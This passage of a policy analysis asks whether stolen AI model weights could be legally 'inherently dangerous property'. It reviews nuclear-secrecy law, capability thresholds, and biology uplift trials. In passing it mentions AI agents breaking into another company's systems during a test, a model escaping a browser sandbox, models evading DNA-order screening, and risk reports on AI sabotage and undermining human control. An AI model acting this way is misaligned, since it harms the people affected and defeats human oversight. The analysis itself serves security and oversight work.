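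A language model also combines scattered public facts, so an answer that explained how to build a nuclear bomb could be restricted data even if every fact in it came from a library. Zhang and Henderson also suggest that if a model's weights contain nuclear weapons information that the public can retrieve, the weights themselves, or the part that holds the information, may have been restricted data since training. They distinguish open-weight models, whose users are hard to restrain, from closed models with filters. If a filter blocks that information, perhaps only the outputs would be restricted data.

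This is the nearest US law comes to treating a model file as dangerous because of what it contains, but the argument has weak points. The 1979 ruling does not bind other courts. The argument is also stronger for a model that has memorized a secret than for one that could work it out. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. The government classified his paper, but the classification did not extend to Phillips himself. A model that can derive a design when asked is in some ways closer to Phillips than to his paper, because the design may not be stored in the weights and may exist only once the model writes it out.

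The distinction between open and closed models is also hard to apply to theft. A closed model's filters might keep its weights from being restricted data while the developer holds them, but a thief can remove the filters. The same weights would then become restricted data around the time they were stolen, even though guards need to know their status beforehand. A court could avoid this problem by considering only what the weights contain, but many more models might then count as restricted data, possibly including some that people have already downloaded.

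Even if the argument succeeded, it would cover only nuclear weapons information, not a model that could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Restricted data is also a class of secrets, with rules about who may share them, whereas the directive's examples of inherently dangerous property include plutonium but not instructions for using it. Weights full of nuclear secrets would be a more natural candidate for the class of vital assets, which only the President can designate. Zhang and Henderson end with doubts about secrecy, writing that if the average person can use a model that reconstructs nuclear secrets, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps than on the information.

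### Proposals that borrow from nuclear law

In summer 2026, Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, proposed a bill that would have the government look for such knowledge before a model's release. The AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act, or ATOMIC Act, would have researchers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks, try to jailbreak them and draw up contingency plans. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the abandoned export rule. It would apply to developers that have used computing power on that scale or have invested $2 billion in AI over the previous five years.

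The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include generating restricted data, or technical help likely to serve someone unlawfully seeking a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. Unauthorized access to a system by a foreign adversary or foreign terrorist organization can also count, which might cover the theft of weights. The bill would provide for testing and planning around these incidents, but it would not create a new class of property. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, described it as research into what models can do: "That's not putting guardrails on it." Any restrictions would come after lawmakers had seen the results.

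*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal, would create a general scale of danger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.

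Unlike the letter to Anthropic, a published scale would let developers know their obligations in advance, as nuclear plants and laboratories do. The government, rather than companies, would also judge how dangerous a model is. But the proposal does not define any of the levels, which is the hard part. It is based on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the CDC's biosafety levels. Biosafety levels govern how laboratory staff handle an organism so that it does not infect them or escape. A separate list, of select agents, is meant to keep pathogens from people who would misuse them. Similarly, a model could need strict testing because it behaves unpredictably, even if a thief could do little harm with it. A single scale would have to distinguish those dangers before anyone could use it to decide how to respond to a theft.

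Some other bills define dangerous models by the deaths or financial damage they could cause, which raises the separate problem of how to measure a model's abilities.

### The June 2026 order and memorandum

The executive order that created the "covered frontier model" label set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Lutnick's first letter came ten days later and made that arrangement look less voluntary. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 was partially released, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. In July, Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer does not take part in the arrangement, and that companies now know this.

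The order and the presidential memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, also have a different aim from a rule for dangerous materials. The memorandum offers companies help against theft, but it also promises national security staff the strongest models "without delay", as Ondrejka (2026) points out in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*. It calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it. Officials could reasonably want both wide use and strong protection, as they do with rifles. But each new site with its own copy of the weights gives thieves another target.

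Some weights may already be on government premises. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, which has its own rules on the use of force, so a military commander could not use Directive 5210.56 to designate weights there as inherently dangerous property. Guards at Los Alamos already protect plutonium, but a model does not gain plutonium's legal status by being on the same site.

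None of these measures contains a public finding that weights are inherently dangerous property. Lutnick's letter of June 12 comes closest, because it named two models and a group of people who should not have them. But Lutnick needed to find only an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence, which an official could do without expecting anyone to die. A commander who wanted to designate a model's weights as inherently dangerous would still have to decide what a thief could do with them. The order's benchmark would offer limited help, because it is classified and measures only cyber abilities.

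## What do capability thresholds for AI models measure?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use capability thresholds to decide when to take more precautions. Each company publishes a list of dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and plans stronger protection for a model that has one. A commander who wanted to know what a thief could do with a model's weights would probably start with the developer's findings. Lawmakers have mostly chosen cruder measures, such as the amount of computing in a training run or the number of people a disaster would kill.

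### The developers' thresholds

The table gives the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, but it still applied the 2025 definitions in September. Some entries refer to RAND's five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the level below it.

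| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Anthropic's existing "ASL-3" security, including precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare expert (one of perhaps a few hundred) whom a well-funded team would need to design and use a new weapon | At least ASL-3; Anthropic recommends roughly RAND level 4 for the whole industry |
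| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Research into stopping the best-resourced attackers; the same recommendation of level 4 |
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | OpenAI's "High" security controls |
| OpenAI: Critical, biology and chemistry | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment | No further development until OpenAI has specified "Critical" controls |
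| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to larger numbers of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | "High" controls |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | No further development until OpenAI has specified "Critical" controls |
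| Google: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Level 2, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states |
| Google: cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at the same scale | The same |
| Google: AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially, or automate the work of any AI research team at Google | Level 3 for the first, level 4 for the second |

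OpenAI has High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement as well. Google has an exploratory threshold for models that can manipulate people, and lower "tracked" levels for some harms that are significant but not severe.

These thresholds concern large-scale disasters. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers events at least as bad as COVID-19. Under the directive, a threat to one person's life is enough to make property inherently dangerous, so a stolen rifle qualifies. A model that could help someone poison a dozen people might fall below every threshold in the table and still put lives at risk.

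In another respect, the thresholds are easier to meet than the directive's definition. Expected harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 extra deaths counts the same as 100 certain deaths. A model could therefore reach Google's threshold because of a disaster that will very probably never happen. The directive, by contrast, requires that possessing the item "would" create the threat.

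### Help compared with what?

All three companies measure how much a model helps relative to an earlier state of technology. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

An old baseline makes sense for a safety policy because, if each company compared its new model with last month's models, the industry's models could become very dangerous through small steps without any single model appearing to add much. But the legal definition depends on marginal risk. A stolen model could be far above the 2021 baseline and still create almost no new threat if an open-weight model from late 2026 would give the thief the same help.

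Google and Anthropic consider marginal risk separately from their thresholds. Google may accept weaker security for a model whose abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker protection. Anthropic must analyze its competitors' models if the risk across the industry is high and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. A commander would need the analysis of marginal risk more than the finding that a model had met a threshold.

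### Who tests the models, and who decides

Google uses "early warning evaluations", with alert levels meant to flag a model before it reaches a threshold. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, because an attacker might do the same. For AI research capabilities, Google also looks at its own rate of progress, because it doubts that outsiders would put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does.

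Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed set of tests in 2024 because such tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early. Its evaluations of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 included trials of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous advice, and tasks on evading the screening of DNA orders. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, Anthropic's more recent judgment on novel weapons depended mostly on people working with the model, who found that it fell short in strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. These abilities are reasonable to look for, but they are much harder for an outsider to check than the weight of a piece of plutonium.

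At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision and then inform the board and the trust. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google gives the decision to an "appropriate governance function", which it does not identify.

The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, objects that OpenAI both defined the "Critical" threshold and assesses its own models against it, though the institute credits the company with disclosing facts against its own interest. Government officials decide which pathogens and nuclear materials are dangerous, but no official has to approve a company's rating of its model. Anthropic has promised an external review of its risk report if a model meets the company's research threshold and the public version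 of the report leaves out important information.

### When tests cannot rule a threshold out

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Developers have then sometimes acted as if it had, saying they could not "rule out" the ability. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company applied ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require them.

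OpenAI's Astra model is the best-documented case, because the company first acted while uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold and later reached a firm conclusion. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra's results on preliminary tests were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. The company began to strengthen encryption and other protections for the weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all of its work as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

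On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also escaped a well-defended browser's sandbox, which isolates the browser from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. It also combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

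For more than three weeks, OpenAI gave Astra's weights extra protection without having found that the model was dangerous enough to need it. That was sound policy despite the considerable expense, because missing a danger could do much more harm than wasting time and money on a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's expanded monitoring, which also covered some other models, added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of one type on hold until August 28, partly because of Astra and partly because AI agents in an earlier OpenAI cyber test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

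But on August 7, a commander could have learned from OpenAI only that its tests had not ruled out a dangerous ability. That is far from showing that a thief's possession of Astra would create an imminent threat.

The rule can also become less informative as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet its research threshold at the time, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It chose to write a sabotage risk report for each stronger model, whether or not the model met the threshold. Google's definition of one of its tracked levels includes the same uncertainty. A model reaches that level when it is stealthy and aware enough of its surroundings that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine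 human control.

### Which thresholds recent models have met

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, as it had with the earlier Claude Opus 5. In November 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

A model can give real help without crossing that higher threshold. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below it, but called this judgment much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Stolen weights are in effect a model without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes Fable 5.1, for general use, and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different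 safeguards. A commander therefore needs the findings about the less restricted configuration, even if the public uses only the other one.

OpenAI released Astra to the public two days after its finding on the model, because it considered the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stronger access controls and encryption for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work on defending computers. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. The refusal rate matters for the safety of the public product but much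 less for theft, because a thief can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Anthropic has also met its threshold for automated research, though in an unusual way. The policy requires either that models be able to replace the whole research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or that the company "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

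Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together improve models as much as 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power would. Over two such years, the factor is 9 × 9 = 81. The company would therefore need a factor of about 81 in a single year, not 18, to say that the rate had doubled.

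In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Such expectations are a good reason to improve security early, since security takes time to build. But the finding is partly a forecast about models that may not exist yet, so it provides little evidence about the danger of any model weights that a thief could steal today.

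The research thresholds also measure more than a model. Google expects faster research to come from systems of models built into how the company works, so it considers the weights alone less important. This is partly why it recommends level 3 instead of something stricter. A thief who took only the weights would not have the laboratory's staff, data and chips, although a rival AI company or a state might have its own.

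### Computing power as a legal threshold

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Under that law, a model counts as "frontier" if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of what it can do. The same figure appears in the abandoned export rule and the ATOMIC Act.

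A developer can estimate this number before training begins. For a conventional language model, a common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Training a model with one trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Another two trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over it. The total would be the same whether the extra text was recipes or virology papers.

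The main objection to using computing power as a measure of danger is that it doesn't account for what the model learns. OpenAI gave another reason for doubt in its 2025 framework, writing that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". A developer can also give a finished model better tools or more time to think, neither of which adds to the training total. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed part of the problem by setting a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

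Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that a developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. By the time the developer finds that the model can help make a weapon, somebody could already steal the weights. With a compute threshold, the developer knows in advance that it must prepare, and regulators can check the figure against records of chips and training time without handling dangerous information. Anthropic's 2024 policy used computing power in roughly this way, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months of other improvements.

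The reply is convincing if the threshold is used to decide which developers must run tests or secure their buildings, but it doesn't help show that a particular file could kill anyone.

### Deaths or dollars

SB 53 also defines catastrophe by its consequences. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In October 2026 Anthropic proposed a similar threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

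These numbers are far below OpenAI's thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under California law without meeting the company's definition of severe harm. Thresholds like these usefully describe the harm people fear, but nobody can observe that harm in a model. A developer has to predict who would use the model, whether they would succeed and how many people would be hurt, and the law gives no formula for making these predictions.

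The financial alternative is poorly suited to a rule on deadly force. An attack that destroyed $1 billion of equipment at an empty factory would count as a catastrophe under California's definition, but the factory's owners would lose only money.

SB 53 comes closer to the directive in its rules on reporting incidents. One kind of "critical safety incident" is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, that results in death or bodily injury. California's lawmakers therefore considered theft but did not presume that it would hurt anyone, since a theft counts under this heading only if someone has died or been injured.

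### The thresholds and the legal definition

The directive defines inherently dangerous property as property whose possession by an unauthorized person would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. No kind of capability threshold covers all five elements of this definition.

| Kind of threshold | Property | Unauthorized person | Possession would create the threat | Imminent | Death or serious bodily harm |
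|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Not covered | Describes users' skill or resources, not whether they stole the model | Measures added help, often against an old baseline | No time limit | Yes, on a large scale |
| Cyberattacks | Not covered | Could be any attacker | Measures the ability to attack, not the effects | No time limit | Possible, but economic damage can be enough |
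| AI research | Not covered | Not covered | Only through later, stronger models | No time limit | Only indirectly |
| Training compute | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deaths or dollars | Not covered | Includes authorized users and the developer | A "foreseeable and material risk" is enough | No time limit | Yes, but property damage can be enough |

Two of OpenAI's criteria for choosing which abilities to track differ in meaning from the elements of the legal definition they resemble. A harm must be "net new", by which OpenAI means new compared with older tools, while the legal definition requires that possession create the threat. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it as soon as the disaster happens or that nobody can undo it. The disaster could still be years away, whereas "imminent" in the directive concerns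 how close the harm is.

The companies' documents also show that theft was often a secondary concern. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it explained that its weapons scenario involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through stolen weights. Its research scenario was mostly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from help with a chemical or biological weapon are unlikely to be able to steal a model. In September, OpenAI named malicious use and unauthorized action by the model as two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm. A thief would be a malicious user, but most of the safeguards OpenAI went on to describe work only on its own service.

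Google's framework even allows the company to openly release the weights of a model that has reached a critical level, if it judges that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Such a decision would make little sense for an item that endangers life as soon as the wrong person has it.

The protections that follow a finding do cover theft. Anthropic's current recommendations call for a strong argument that neither ordinary use nor theft of the weights would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints. The findings are also useful evidence, because a model's capabilities limit what a thief can do with it. A commander could reasonably rely on a negative finding to reject the "inherently dangerous" label for a given danger, provided the tests were good and the harm was as large as the harm the threshold is set for.

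A positive finding would matter most at OpenAI's Critical level for biology, if the model could complete the production of a biological threat without human help. Someone who stole the weights would then need little skill and fewer steps to make a weapon. But they would still need the laboratory equipment, and Astra's Critical rating was for cybersecurity, not biology.

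## How much would stolen weights help someone make a biological weapon?

Someone who stole a model's weights would get the model without most of its protections against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can offer Fable to everyone because it adds safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Most of these safeguards run on Anthropic's own systems and would not be copied with the weights. Programs called classifiers screen conversations and block dangerous ones, investigators look for patterns of misuse, and the company can ban accounts.

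Stolen weights include the model's trained refusals, but a thief can remove them with further training. Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack these safeguards. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or sensitive biology tasks, although Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions much.

The remaining filters matter most for people with some training. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Monitoring catches other cases. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological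 weapons, until Anthropic blocked them. Anthropic could not have seen these conversations if the scientists had been using stolen weights.

However, safeguards do not always stop ordinary users. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that 89.6 percent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from models despite the safeguards. A theft adds less danger if a paying customer can already get the same answers. Anthropic has since introduced stronger classifiers, which have probably widened the gap between what a customer and a thief can get.

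### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on novices comes from a trial that Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 people to use only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the conditions were fairly close to those for someone using stolen weights.

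Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The main measure was the share of people who completed the middle three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

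The models might therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.62. Even at the top of that range, only about 17 percent of people with a model would have succeeded (6.6 percent × 2.62), and they were working in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked.

Some results suggested that the model helped. In the model group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. When they pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

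So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices many times more successful in the lab, but weak evidence that they didn't help at all.

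Forecasters had expected models to help more than they did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology. On average, they predicted a success rate of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. A commander who relied on expert opinion alone could also have overestimated how much models help.

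### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the null result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models might not help novices much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the DNA task, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA. On their last attempt, only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Of them, 12 succeeded, or 41 percent, compared with 20 percent of everyone who requested materials.

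The models often gave wrong advice, so lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect.

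Other laboratory studies are too small to be conclusive. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had no laboratory experience, the group with an AI model did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Written work and trained people

Models help much more with written tasks. Zhang compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Anthropic has tested people with doctorates in biology, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its results for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. *Section 2*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from a trial in which experts wrote instructions for making a difficult but already published virus.

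| Test | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: bench work, 2025 models | 153 novices | Internet only | 5.2% succeeded with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang: written tasks | Novices | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic: written protocols and scenarios, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Internet only | Average score of 0.64 with models, 0.37 without |
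| Anthropic: written virus protocol, Mythos Preview | Biology experts | The older Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 critical failures with the new model, 6.6 with the old |
| Anthropic: research plan on viruses that infect bacteria, Mythos 5.2 | 16 people | Graders' estimate of the work without the model | 16 hours with the model, 15 working days without |

The kind of task explains the large difference between the first two results better than safeguards do. Hong and colleagues found no significant effect even though their models had no classifiers, whereas Zhang's participants got a large benefit despite the safeguards. A model can complete much of a written task by itself, and Zhang found that models working alone often beat novices using them. In the lab, a novice has to notice what went wrong, describe it to the model and follow its advice. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 percent of the model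 group never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

Expertise also affects how much people get out of a model. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Some of the errors were serious, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic also had its own STEM fellows try to design a new or enhanced biological agent with the model. The fellows found they needed subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful information, and reviewers still rated their plans only marginally feasible.

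Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. Experts guiding the model also produced attack scenarios that they rated largely feasible. In the Mythos Preview trials, Anthropic found that experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, but that every plan by participants who had doctorates but lacked the experts' specialist background had critical shortcomings. The model seems to speed up people who already have dangerous expertise more than it gives that expertise to other biologists.

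A benign exercise gives some evidence the other way. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. A model might similarly help a weapons team whose biologists came from the wrong field. The exercise cannot show how large that effect would be, because it had only five teams and all of them used a model.

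Most of these groups were small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group in Anthropic's 2025 trial of written weapons planning had 8 to 10 people. MCNAIR reports that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations, and that only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. One gave it a score of zero, and the other two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert.

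Models have also improved since the bench trial. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.221. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons.

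The trials with a control group also compared models with the internet alone, not with the best open-weight model, so they do not measure the marginal risk relevant to the legal question. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is closer to what a commander needs, because it shows what a newer model adds to an older one. The newer model led to about a third fewer critical failures, but Opus 4.6 is not an open-weight model, and nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol.

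### The steps between the weights and a death

Someone with stolen weights would still have to complete several steps to kill people with a biological weapon, including obtaining a pathogen. A model could shorten some of these steps much more than others.

| Step | How much a model could help |
|---|---|
| Intent | Very little, because the person must already want to kill. |
| Running the model | Very little at first, because the thief needs suitable computers before the model can give any advice. |
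| Planning | A great deal. Reviewers found Mythos 5.1 very strong on logistics and scenario selection, though it was overoptimistic. |
| Materials and equipment | Somewhat, through advice on what is needed, but the person must still obtain them. |
| Laboratory skill | Somewhat. The 2025 trial suggests a modest benefit, and newer models may give more. |
| Time | A lot for reading and design, much less for growing cells and repeating failed experiments. |
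| Avoiding detection | Somewhat. The developer can no longer watch the conversations, but suppliers, neighbors and police still might notice something. |

The bench trial covered only part of this chain. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. A real attacker would therefore be less likely to succeed than the trial's rates suggest, unless they had more time, skill or help than the participants.

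Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA orders that get past suppliers' safety checks. The model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to stop reporting this test because it doubts that the scores show whether such designs would work biologically.

The time savings are probably the most relevant to whether a threat is imminent. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, graders thought that two working days with the model had produced what would otherwise take 15. But no report from these exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and faster planning doesn't bring an attack proportionally closer if the plan is unlikely to work.

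### A novice, a trained group and a state

The evidence does not come close to showing that stolen weights "would create an imminent threat" in a novice's hands. Most people in the trial failed with or without a model, even with eight weeks and a working laboratory. Current models would probably help more, but a novice would still have trouble spotting the models' mistakes. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes analysts' argument that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker. Stolen weights would make the information easier to get, but the attacker would still need the materials.

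A trained group is the most worrying case. AI can already help experts do real biological work. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points to scientists who recently used AI to produce novel viruses, and argues for building several layers of defense before such abilities advance further. Anthropic was also concerned about well-resourced attackers using Mythos 5 without safeguards. Suppose a group had a laboratory, the necessary materials and a known plan to kill, but lacked one kind of expertise. If the weights supplied that expertise, the theft could bring an attack much closer, and the group might then have both the capability and the demonstrated intent that the military's 2005 rules mention.

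In that case, however, the threat would be imminent mostly because of facts about the group. A commander who classifies weights in advance doesn't know who will steal them. The trials so far suggest that the weights could make a typical trained group faster and somewhat more likely to succeed, but they don't show that such a group could go from a stolen model to a working weapon. Under a lower standard of certainty, that added risk might be enough to classify the weights as inherently dangerous, given how many people a successful attack could kill.

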